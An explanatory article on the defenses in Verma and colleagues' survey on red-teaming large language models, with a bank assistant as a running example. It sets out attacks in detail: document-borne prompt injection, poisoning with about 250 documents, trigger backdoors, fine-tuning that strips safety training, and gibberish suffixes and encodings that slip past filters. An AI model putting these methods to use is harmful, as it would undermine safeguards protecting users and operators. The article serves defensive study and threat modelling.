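# Defenses against attacks on large language models in the survey by Apurv Verma and colleagues

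## What the survey covers and how it sorts defenses

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained to predict text. Chatbots, search tools, coding assistants and software agents run on LLMs, and many companies connect them to private documents and to tools that can send messages or move money. This access gives other people reasons to attack them. Developers try to find a system's weaknesses before others do by attacking it with permission, which is called red-teaming. The practice began in US military simulations during the Cold War and spread to computer security, airport security and AI.

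Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, review the known attacks on LLMs and the defenses against them. Their threat model describes who might attack a system, what access they have and what they want. *AI Red Teaming Design Threat Models and Tools*, a guide from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines the term slightly differently, as a description of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise. Verma and colleagues put more weight on the attacker's access and organize their whole account of attacks by it.

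### The two versions

The survey has ten authors, from the financial data company Bloomberg, the New Jersey Institute of Technology and Harvard. They posted it in July 2024. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2025) published an expanded version under the same title in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2025.

The two versions, ten months apart, treat defenses similarly. Both sort them into the same three classes and include a summary table, which grew from 47 methods to 50. Two of the additions, Vaccine and T-Vaccine, are training methods that try to prevent harmful fine-tuning from removing a model's safety behavior. The third puts a statistical upper limit on the risk of bad output when a model answers from retrieved documents.

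The classification of attacks changed more visibly. The 2024 version put jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to act against its safety training or its application's instructions, in their own class. The journal version includes them under direct attacks, reducing the number of attack classes from five to four. It ends with recommendations that apply to defenders as much as to red teams, including securing the supply chain of data and model weights and recording harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

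### The stages of a model's life

Verma and colleagues divide an LLM's life into four stages. In pre-training, the model learns general language skills from a very large collection of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on selected examples to follow requests or work in a particular field. In preference tuning, people judge the model's answers, and further training pushes it toward the ones they prefer. This is the standard way to teach a model to behave safely. In deployment, the finished model becomes part of a product, often together with search systems, databases, filters and tools.

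Different people can interfere at each stage. Anyone who can edit a public web page may be able to influence pre-training, and Verma and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others showing that poisoning training data collected from the web is practical. The annotators who write or rate answers could corrupt the two tuning stages. After deployment, the system can be reached by every customer and by anyone who writes a document it reads.

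### Sorting attacks by access

The survey calls each place where an attacker can act an entry point. Its four classes of attack run from the least access to the most:

- Direct attacks need only the application's input box or the model's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model.
- Infusion attacks go through in-context data, which is the material the model reads while it works, such as retrieved documents, worked examples and descriptions of tools. Other writers usually call this indirect prompt injection.
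- Inference attacks tamper with the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer.
- Training attacks need the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its training data or the training process.

Planning an attack may require different access from executing it, and Verma and colleagues classify such an attack by whichever phase needs more. For example, a backdoor is hidden behavior that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when a trigger is present. An ordinary user may be able to set it off by typing the trigger, but it counts as a training attack because someone first had to reach the training data. A defender can tell from the class where the attack started, but may be able to stop it elsewhere, for instance by catching the trigger in the prompt.

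The ordering also gives a rough idea of how many people could attempt an attack. HackAPrompt, a public competition to attack three models, collected more than 600,000 adversarial prompts. Verma and colleagues expect tampering with weights or training data to come mainly from insiders and state agencies. That expectation is reasonable while a company keeps its weights secret, but weaker for open-weight models, since anyone can download one, alter it and offer the altered copy to others.

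Attackers with little access can still be dangerous. The survey cites experiments by Li and colleagues in which human attackers needed only to talk to the model and succeeded more than 70% of the time over conversations of several turns, well above the rate for automated attacks.

A threat model has to cover what an attacker wants as well as what the attacker's access allows. Verma and colleagues adapt four targets from earlier work on machine learning security by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. Attacks on confidentiality target the owner's secrets, such as the model's weights or an application's hidden instructions. Attacks on privacy target sensitive data about users or confidential data from the training set. Attacks on integrity aim to produce harmful or incorrect output, and attacks on availability aim to make the service slow, poor or unreachable, for example by using up its quota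 of requests. A hostile journalist who wants an embarrassing false statement and a hacker who wants phishing messages in the model's replies are both attacking integrity, though the damage would be very different in kind.

### Three classes of defense

An extrinsic defense filters the model's inputs and outputs or alters the prompt, without changing the model. The most common kind is a guardrail, a separate classifier or rule that checks prompts or outputs and blocks harmful ones. An intrinsic defense changes the model, mostly by training. A holistic defense combines several methods or protects the system as a whole, and can include design decisions such as which settings an API offers users.

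Whether a defense is extrinsic or intrinsic depends on whether it changes the model, but a holistic defense may well include both kinds, so the three categories are not strictly parallel. Verma and colleagues also note that many defenses work against more than one type of attack, so attacks and defenses don't match one to one.

The division is useful mainly because access limits defenders as well as attackers. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, while prompt-based methods typically need no training or train only a smaller helper model. A firm that uses a model through an API can therefore filter its inputs and outputs, isolate documents and restrict tools, but it cannot retrain the model on its own.

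### A worked example: a bank's assistant

The survey describes a test close to a real business case, in which Pelrine and colleagues attacked a fictional food delivery service they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The assistant had functions for placing orders and checking whether a customer was eligible for a refund. A customer's message was enough to make it disclose details of its internal functions and pass unchecked input to a database, without any change to the functions themselves.

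Suppose a bank rents a model through an API and builds an assistant that reads documents, looks up account records and can issue refunds. The table lists the assistant's entry points in order of access.

| Entry point | Possible harm | Defense | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The assistant grants a refund the rules forbid (integrity) | Filter on prompts; eligibility check in the refund software itself | Bank |
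| API settings and stored data | An attacker recovers the bank's hidden instructions (confidentiality) or customers' text from a search database (privacy) | Fewer details in API responses; random noise in the database's numerical codes for text | Provider for the API, bank for the database |
| Documents the assistant reads | Instructions hidden in a receipt trigger a payment (integrity) or expose account details (privacy) | Isolation of documents from tools; employee approval for refunds | Bank |
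| Model activations | Someone on the serving machines steers the model toward unsafe answers (integrity) | Strict access control and monitoring of the machines | Provider |
| Weights and training data | A backdoor makes the assistant approve refunds when a trigger appears (integrity) | Data screening, integrity checks on model files, retraining | Whoever trains the model |

Attacks can reduce availability at several of these points. The simplest case is a flood of requests that uses up the bank's API quota. The bank can respond by limiting how many requests each customer may send.

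The eligibility check is probably the most valuable entry in the table. Ordinary software can confirm that a transaction exists, that it belongs to this customer and that the amount is within the limit. With that check in place, even a model fully controlled by an attacker could not pay out more than the rules allow. The provider cannot do this for the bank because it does not know the bank's rules or who its customers are.

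Attacks through documents are harder to defend against because the attacker may never interact with the assistant. A dishonest merchant could prepare a receipt that an innocent customer then uploads, and a filter that checks only the customer's message would miss the attack. Verma and colleagues recommend isolating tool execution and controlling how components interact. For the bank, this could mean that the assistant has no refund tool while it reads outside material.

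The bank can do much less against the harms in the last two rows. It can question its provider, test the model before use and switch providers. If it adapts the model through a fine-tuning service, the bank has to screen the examples it supplies, while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. If the bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, it can retrain the model, but it also takes over the provider's duties, including checking that nobody tampered with the downloaded file.

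A bank's assistant that invents an account balance does harm even without a malicious prompt. Verma and colleagues point out that in financial and legal applications, invented facts may be a greater risk than the harms that general safety lists emphasize. They advise firms to adapt those lists to their own field.

### What the defense chapter leaves out

Verma and colleagues call the chapter a "high-level overview" and refer readers to other surveys for more. Its summary table lists 50 methods, with a category and short description for each, and marks whether the method is free and whether it is extrinsic. The table marks 29 as extrinsic: eight guardrails, fourteen methods that work through the prompt, one that changes how the model selects its words, four forms of certification, and two tools that scan a model for weaknesses but do not block anything.

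An extrinsic mark is only a rough guide to whether a firm like the bank could use a method. For example, one of the prompt methods requires the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Verma and colleagues also discuss withholding those probabilities from API users as a defense against model theft. Customers of a provider that did so might be unable to use the method.

The classification is also inconsistent in places. The chapter's text classifies pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, as extrinsic, but the table does not. The table seems right, since pruning changes the model. Another method detects unsafe prompts by inspecting the model's gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust weights. The table doesn't mark this method as extrinsic, although it leaves the model unchanged. The column seems to depend more on whether a defense needs access to the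 weights than on the stated definition.

The table has no column for holistic defense and no row for AutoDefense, a system of several cooperating LLMs that the chapter describes under that heading. The caption does not explain "free" either. Every method carries the mark except OpenAI's moderation endpoint and the Perspective API, which are both services run by companies, so the mark may mean that a method is openly available. Some of the marked methods require retraining a large model, which is expensive, so "free" can hardly mean that a method costs nothing to run.

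The most serious gap in the table is the lack of success rates. It also doesn't show how many harmless requests each defense blocks, or whether anyone tested the defense against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. Part of this omission is reasonable, because researchers test their methods on different models with different collections of attacks, and Verma and colleagues warn that some evaluations count a made-up answer as a real safety failure. Comparing figures from separate papers could easily mislead. But they also recommend that red teams document both successful attacks and wrongful refusals, and the table includes neither for the defenses it lists.

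The table also includes no method newer than 2024. A team that knows which entry points it has to protect can still use the table to find candidate defenses, but it would need the original papers, more recent results and tests on its own system to choose among them.

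## Protecting the training data and the model

Model developers can start by protecting their training data, which Verma and colleagues discuss briefly. They recommend removing duplicates and using differentially private training, both for privacy rather than to protect against planted data.

Removing duplicates helps because a model is much more likely to memorize a passage that appears many times. This step is now routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing exact and near copies from the Beam language model's data before training to reduce memorization, and also scrubbing sensitive personal information from the text. Differentially private training limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds random noise, which puts a mathematical bound on what the finished model can reveal about that example.

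### When a privacy filter leaks

Citing *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023), the survey warns that these filters can open a side channel, a leak of information through an ordinary design choice. A duplicate filter deletes one record because it resembles another, so whether each record is kept depends on whether the other is present. Someone who knows how the filter works can check whether one record survived and infer whether the other was in the data.

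Debenedetti and colleagues measured this on small image classifiers. When the filter deleted every copy of a duplicated image, their attack identified 98% of the training images it targeted, while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 images outside the training set. Without the filter, the best earlier attack identified about 6%. Keeping one copy of each exact duplicate cut the attack's success to about 41%. The rates for a large language model could differ considerably, but the dependence between records exists there too.

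The duplicate filter also interferes with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee assumes that adding one record changes the training set by only one record. With the filter, a new record can cause several others to be deleted, which breaks the guarantee. But differentially private training works poorly on data with many duplicates, because leakage grows exponentially with the number of copies. Debenedetti and colleagues still advise developers to remove duplicates, since leaving them in is riskier.

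Memorization filters, which stop a model from repeating its training text word for word, have a similar weakness, because users can infer from a blocked answer that the text was in the training set. Debenedetti and colleagues used this signal to work out the cutoff date of the training data behind GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They also recovered private cryptographic keys from the training set of a public language model, and the method works even for keys the model has not memorized.

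### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

On data poisoning, the survey cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pre-training text can produce effects that last through later safety training. Large models train on hundreds of billions of tokens (word pieces), so 0.1% is a large amount of text. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, it would be 260 million.

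Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of poisoned data hardly matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents taught a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of the share in the survey's figure. The share also hardly mattered in fine-tuning, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

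The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the effects outlasted safety training. Souly and colleagues did not, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Gibberish is also an easy behavior to teach, and a backdoor that makes an agent approve refunds might take more documents. So 250 is not a known threshold for corrupting a finished product. The experiments do undermine the idea that a bigger training set dilutes the poison, since the attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents while the defender has more text to check.

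### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

Developers can also filter pre-training data so that a model never learns certain subjects. The survey barely covers this method, and the best-known test of it appeared after the survey was published. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon.

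O'Brien and colleagues' filter works in two stages. Software first searches each document for blocklisted terms and keeps any document with fewer than two. More than 90% of the collection passed this stage. A small classifier then reads the rest and decides which to remove. Because so few documents reach the classifier, it used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pre-training documents.

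They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text and then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pre-training within several hundred steps. Scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a later-stage method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful material.

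The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt included a passage containing it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage in the prompt.

Newer work suggests that filtering alone may be easier to undo than these results imply. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their filtered model with about one billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. They then added a training step after every 50 ordinary ones to make the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. With this change, the model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many. The advantage grew with model size and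 was threefold in their smallest model.

*Deep Ignorance* scored answers to questions about biological threats, while *DETER* measured how well much smaller models predict text, so the figures of 300 million and 100,000 tokens aren't directly comparable. Still, whether a model counts as resistant clearly depends on the test. Even 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pre-training data for Glarou and Jaggi's model, and an attacker with the weights could easily train on that many.

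Deciding what to remove is also difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labeling at scale as the critical challenge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that useful documents can contain unwanted passages. Removing those documents entirely also removes good text. A filter for dangerous subjects offers little protection against poisoning, because a poisoned document need not mention one.

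### Safety training and wrongful refusals

Verma and colleagues treat preference tuning as the main defense inside the model. It relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer and scores the LLM's answers during training. The survey cites experiments by Ganguli and colleagues, who collected nearly 39,000 attacks and found that models trained this way became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds of model they tested showed no such trend. However, Harandizadeh and colleagues found that reward models rate the exposure of personal information as less serious than other kinds of harm, which is a concern for banks.

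Many jailbreaks exploit conflicts between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe. Goal prioritization uses training examples and reminders in the prompt to instruct the model to put safety first when those goals conflict. The instruction hierarchy, from Wallace and colleagues, addresses conflicts between sources by training the model to give an application developer's instructions priority over a user's, and a user's over anything in a web page or a tool's output. For the bank's assistant, a payment order hidden in a receipt would rank last. The model still has to recognize that the order comes from the receipt, so the training reduces the risk of this attack but doesn't eliminate it.

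Verma and colleagues stress that safety training can lead to over-refusal, in which models sometimes reject harmless questions because of a single alarming word, as with "How do I make someone explode with laughter?" They argue that a model that refuses everything sensitive only looks secure, and that frustrated users find workarounds that leave them less safe. They introduce the instruction hierarchy right after this problem, but it would not help with the question about laughter, where no instructions conflict. Training on harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones seems a more direct remedy, and counting wrongful refusals would show whether it works.

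Safety training is also shallow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, says that it often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Peng and colleagues, whom the survey cites, found that a model stays safe under small changes to its weights, within what they call a safety basin, but that its behavior deteriorates sharply beyond it.

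### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training tries to make a model robust by attacking it during training. The survey describes it in words as a min-max problem, which in standard notation looks like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and D is the training data, made up of inputs x and desired outputs y. The attacker changes an input by δ, chosen from the set Δ of permitted changes. The model's output is then f<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ), and the loss L measures how far that output is from y. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the training data. The inner part searches for the permitted change that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

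With images, the perturbation δ can be a tiny change in each pixel's brightness. Text has no equivalent, because nothing lies halfway between two words and swapping one word can change a sentence's meaning. Researchers therefore write attacks by hand or search through possible substitutions, which is slow and covers only the kinds of attack they thought of.

Latent adversarial training, from Casper and colleagues, avoids the problem by adding δ to the model's internal activations. Activations are ordinary numbers, so the gradient can be used directly to find a small shift that would push the model toward bad behavior. One such shift may correspond to many prompts, including some that nobody has written. But some shifts may correspond to no possible prompt, and training against those is wasted.

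O'Brien and colleagues tested this method combined with circuit breaking. The combination performed about as well overall as circuit breaking alone and tended to do better against some prompt-based attacks. Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid both.

### Defenses against harmful fine-tuning

The survey reports that fine-tuning on 10 to 100 hostile examples can be enough to remove a model's safety behavior, and that ordinary fine-tuning data sometimes weakens it unintentionally. Defenses exist for every stage of fine-tuning. The survey's summary table omits several defenses discussed in the text, including Safe LoRA and Antidote.

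Vaccine works before the fine-tuning, while the provider is still training the model to be safe. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, observed that harmful examples shift a model's internal representations of text, and they suspected that this drift causes the loss of safety. Their method applies the min-max idea to the drift. As *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) explains, each training step has two passes. The first finds the shift that most disrupts the model's safe answers, and the second trains the model to give safe answers despite it. Storing a shift for every layer takes a lot of memory, so T-Vaccine, the variant that *Targeted Vaccine* introduces, disturbs only selected layers. Huang and colleagues reported that Vaccine made Llama 2, OPT and Vicuna more robust and kept their ability to reason about harmless prompts.

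Safe LoRA acts during fine-tuning. LoRA adapts a model with less compute by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024) compare versions of a model from before and after safety training to find the directions in which that training moved the weights. They then project the additional weights of some layers onto those directions, which removes the parts that point in other directions. In their experiments, a model fine-tuned on purely malicious data stayed about as safe as the original. Lisa, another method for this stage, alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data, and limits how far the model drifts at each turn, according to *Antibody* (2026). Both methods require control of the training run, so they don't stop an attacker who has downloaded the weights and can fine-tune the model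 without them.

The last stage comes after fine-tuning. *Antidote* (2024) observes that earlier defenses depended on the customer's training settings. After training, it removes the weights that contribute most to harmful answers, regardless of how those weights arose. A provider could apply this method to every customer's model before deployment.

Those early results came from the developers of each method. Later tests have found much weaker protection, at least from the defenses that act before fine-tuning. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied six defenses, including Vaccine, to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the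 end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to a shared design. Each defense is built to resist a limited attacker, for example one who can shift the activations only so far or train for only a few steps, and attackers can exceed that limit once the model is released. However, a defense called VAA kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the attack also damaged the model's general abilities, making the model less useful to an attacker.

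Other comparisons from 2026 also found these defenses fragile. In the tests of *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), models trained with Vaccine and with a related method called Booster refused every harmful prompt before any attack. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, the Vaccine model refused 30% and the Booster model 50%, a difference that a test at release would not have shown.

The attacker's settings also matter a great deal. In one set of runs in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), raising the learning rate fivefold increased the attack's success rate from 16.5% to 78.7% against Vaccine and from 0.4% to 62.7% against Booster. The researchers were proposing a rival defense, so they had a reason to look for settings where the older ones fail, but a real attacker has the same reason. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of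 Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that both methods need careful tuning and that researchers have mostly tested them on harmful data similar to the data used to train the defenses.

A provider that runs a fine-tuning service can benefit from a defense that only delays the attack, because the provider sets the number of steps and the learning rate and can test the result before anyone uses it. A delay helps much less when the weights are open. In that case, keeping knowledge out of the pre-training data looks more durable, but it probably won't do much against harms that need no special knowledge, such as insults or simple scams.

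### Backdoors and the effect of clean data

A backdoor is difficult to find because the defender doesn't know the trigger. BEEAR, a method from Zeng and colleagues that the survey describes, works without knowing it. They found that different triggers all push the model's internal representations in a similar direction, which they call a "uniform drift". BEEAR also uses the min-max idea. It first searches for a shift that brings out the unwanted behavior, then adjusts the weights until the model behaves safely despite that shift. The defender does need to know what kind of bad behavior to look for, so a search for dangerous advice could miss a backdoor that makes the model approve refunds.

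Catching the poison before training would be better, but recent experiments show that checks of the data can easily fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with almost no effect on their own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean data. In their main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

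They found the same pattern in other settings. The table gives the share of responses that showed the planted behavior when the trigger was present.

| Planted behavior | Trigger | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | User named Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering like someone from the 19th century | User named Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | A prompt that says only passing a grading script matters | 6.7% | 15.7% |
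| Reading other digits as a 7 | White patch on the image | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows come from a language model with eight billion parameters and the last from a small image classifier.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on simple regression. Suppose the model predicts the planted behavior as *a* × task + *b* × trigger, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the poisoned data the task and the trigger always occur together, so the examples determine only the sum *a* + *b*, and training tends to put the weight on the task. The behavior then does not appear when Michael asks about something other than number lists. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behavior, so they push *a* toward zero. Then *b* has to account for the behavior, and the name alone triggers it.

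This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of danger. In a training set of fixed size, the German backdoor was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all were. The effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data that closely resembled them, and unrelated training data weakened it.

Approving data one batch at a time can miss a backdoor. Suppose the bank buys customer-service examples from a vendor, fine-tunes a trial model on them alone and finds nothing wrong. Mixing them with its own, similar examples could still create a backdoor. A better test would use the model trained on the full mixture, with prompts that include features specific to each source, such as a name or a standard opening line.

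## Filtering and checking prompts and outputs

A request to the bank's assistant can pass through two guardrails. If a customer asks for a refund, an input guardrail reads the message and either blocks it or passes it on. The application then adds the bank's own instructions and any documents it has looked up, and sends the whole text to the model. An output guardrail reads the answer before the customer sees it. If the assistant can issue refunds, the output guardrail also has to read the model's request to the refund software before the software acts.

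Verma and colleagues call moderation services and guardrails the first line of defense. A typical example is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe using a list of risk categories. Most such classifiers produce a score, and the firm using the classifier chooses the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. The firm can correct excessive blocking in minutes by raising the threshold, which it can't do for over-refusal that a model learned in training.

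Guardrails introduce new weaknesses. Attackers can target the guardrail model itself, and a blocked answer can leak information, as happens with memorization filters. Verma and colleagues recommend that red teams test an application with all its guardrails on, because real attackers will face that system.

### Perplexity, altered copies and reminders

Some automated attacks add a string of tokens to a harmful request, and the string often looks like gibberish. Perplexity filters look for such text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a passage:

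$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token w<sub>i</sub> given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20.

Because the perplexity formula averages over all the tokens in a prompt, a short piece of gibberish can go unnoticed in a long prompt. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token string of gibberish has a perplexity of 10,000. Adding the string to 20 ordinary tokens raises the prompt's perplexity to about 450, but adding it to 480 ordinary tokens raises it to only about 26. A filter can address this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately.

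Fluent attacks are harder for perplexity filters to catch, because perplexity depends on how predictable the wording is, and a harmful request in plain English can be as predictable as a harmless one. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point to automated attacks that already produce natural-looking text and pass these filters. A strict filter may well also block harmless messages full of account numbers or computer code.

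SmoothLLM also exploits the oddness of machine-made strings, which often stop working when a few characters change. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The vote helps less against jailbreaks in ordinary language, because the model can still understand them despite typing errors, much as it can an ordinary question. Using ten copies also requires ten calls to the model, and a random change to a digit in an amount could matter for a bank.

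With self-reminders, the application surrounds the customer's message with text reminding the model to answer responsibly. This adds almost no overhead, but the evidence for such instructions is mixed. In the experiments by Ganguli and colleagues that the survey cites, telling a model to be helpful, honest and harmless was not always an effective defense.

### Separating instructions from data

Verma and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a website inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, the visitor can type in a command of their own. The standard remedy is to send the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Verma and colleagues suggest similarly keeping instructions apart from input in prompts, and marking the input with quotation marks or special formatting.

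The remedy for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt. A database follows fixed rules about what counts as a command, but a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, including the quotation marks around a receipt. Those marks may make the model less likely to obey a hidden order, but they don't guarantee that it will ignore one.

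The NCSC believes that many developers are comparing prompt injection to the wrong thing, according to *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches* (Mitchell, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the agency advises concentrating on limiting the damage, because the weakness may never be fully fixed.

### Can any filter be complete?

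The survey mentions a theoretical objection to using one model to detect undesirable content from another. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) bases this objection on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it ever produces a certain output. The same is true of any other property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. Language models can write programs and follow instructions that amount to programs, so no filter can correctly judge the behavior of all of them.

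Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length, but they offer another argument that does. Suppose the user and the model share a reversible code, and the filter sees only the coded answer. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded forbidden text, so the filter could catch all of them only by blocking everything. They add that users can sometimes assemble a forbidden result from several individually harmless answers.

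These arguments rule out a perfect filter, but they do not show that a filter must miss many of the attacks people actually try. The argument about codes also assumes that the model can apply the code without mistakes and that the filter cannot decode it. A filter that reads the prompt together with the answer may detect the code being set up. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the matter as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

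### Erase-and-check

Success against old attacks is weak evidence that a defense will withstand new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A certified defense provides a mathematical guarantee against every attack of a defined kind, including new ones.

Erase-and-check, from Kumar and colleagues, is a certified defense against text added to a harmful prompt. It deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker can add at most 20 tokens at the end, the method runs 21 checks, one on the full prompt and one after removing each of the last 20 tokens in turn, starting from the end.

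The number grows quickly when the added tokens could be anywhere. For a 30-token prompt with up to three added tokens in one block, there are 88 versions to check. If the three could be scattered, the method has to try every way of removing up to three tokens:

$$1 + 30 + \binom{30}{2} + \binom{30}{3} = 1 + 30 + 435 + 4{,}060 = 4{,}526$$

When adversarial tokens could be scattered through the prompt, Kumar and colleagues' faster filter took about 0.3 seconds per prompt when erasing up to two tokens and 28 seconds when erasing up to six.

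The guarantee follows from a simple observation. If an attacker adds no more tokens than the method can erase, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt. The filter will see that version, and if it recognizes the original as harmful, the method blocks the attack. In symbols:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}\big[\text{EC}(P+\alpha)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}\big[F(P)\big] \quad\text{for every } \alpha \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}$$

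P is a prompt drawn from a collection H of harmful prompts, α is the added text, and d is the largest number of tokens the method erases. F(P) is 1 if the filter flags the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and EC is defined the same way for erase-and-check. The share of attacks caught is therefore at least the share of plain harmful prompts that the filter catches. There is no guarantee for harmful prompts that the filter misses in their plain form.

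With Llama 2 as the filter, the guaranteed detection rate was 92% on 520 harmful prompts. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, it was 100% on 120 prompts. The small filter was trained on other prompts from the same collection, so it might do worse on other kinds of harmful requests. Erasing still protected this filter, since without it an attack that added just 12 tokens reduced the detection rate from 100% to zero. But the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that reword the request instead of adding to it.

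Each extra version checked adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block about 19% of harmless prompts. The versions overlap heavily, so the actual results were much better. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the method passed about 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Wrongly blocking 2% to 3% of harmless prompts would still draw complaints from users. Kumar and colleagues also tested checking only a random 30% of the versions. This took under 0.03 seconds per prompt and caught more than 90% of the attacks they tried, but it doesn't provide the guarantee.

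### Isolate-then-aggregate

Isolate-then-aggregate protects retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search has found. Verma and colleagues wrongly credit the method to Zou and colleagues' *PoisonedRAG* (2024), both in their text and in their summary table. *PoisonedRAG* introduced an attack that plants false texts in a database, and the defenses it tried, including paraphrasing and perplexity filters, were insufficient. The method comes from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), who call it RobustRAG and test it against attacks including PoisonedRAG.

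An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single bad passage can change the answer. RobustRAG can instead ask the model the same question ten times, using a different passage each time, so one bad passage affects only one of the ten answers. For a multiple-choice question, the system then takes a vote. Suppose the other nine passages produce five votes for the leading answer and three for the next. The attacker can add one vote to the second answer, but the leading answer still wins five to four. If the lead were only one vote, the result would not be guaranteed.

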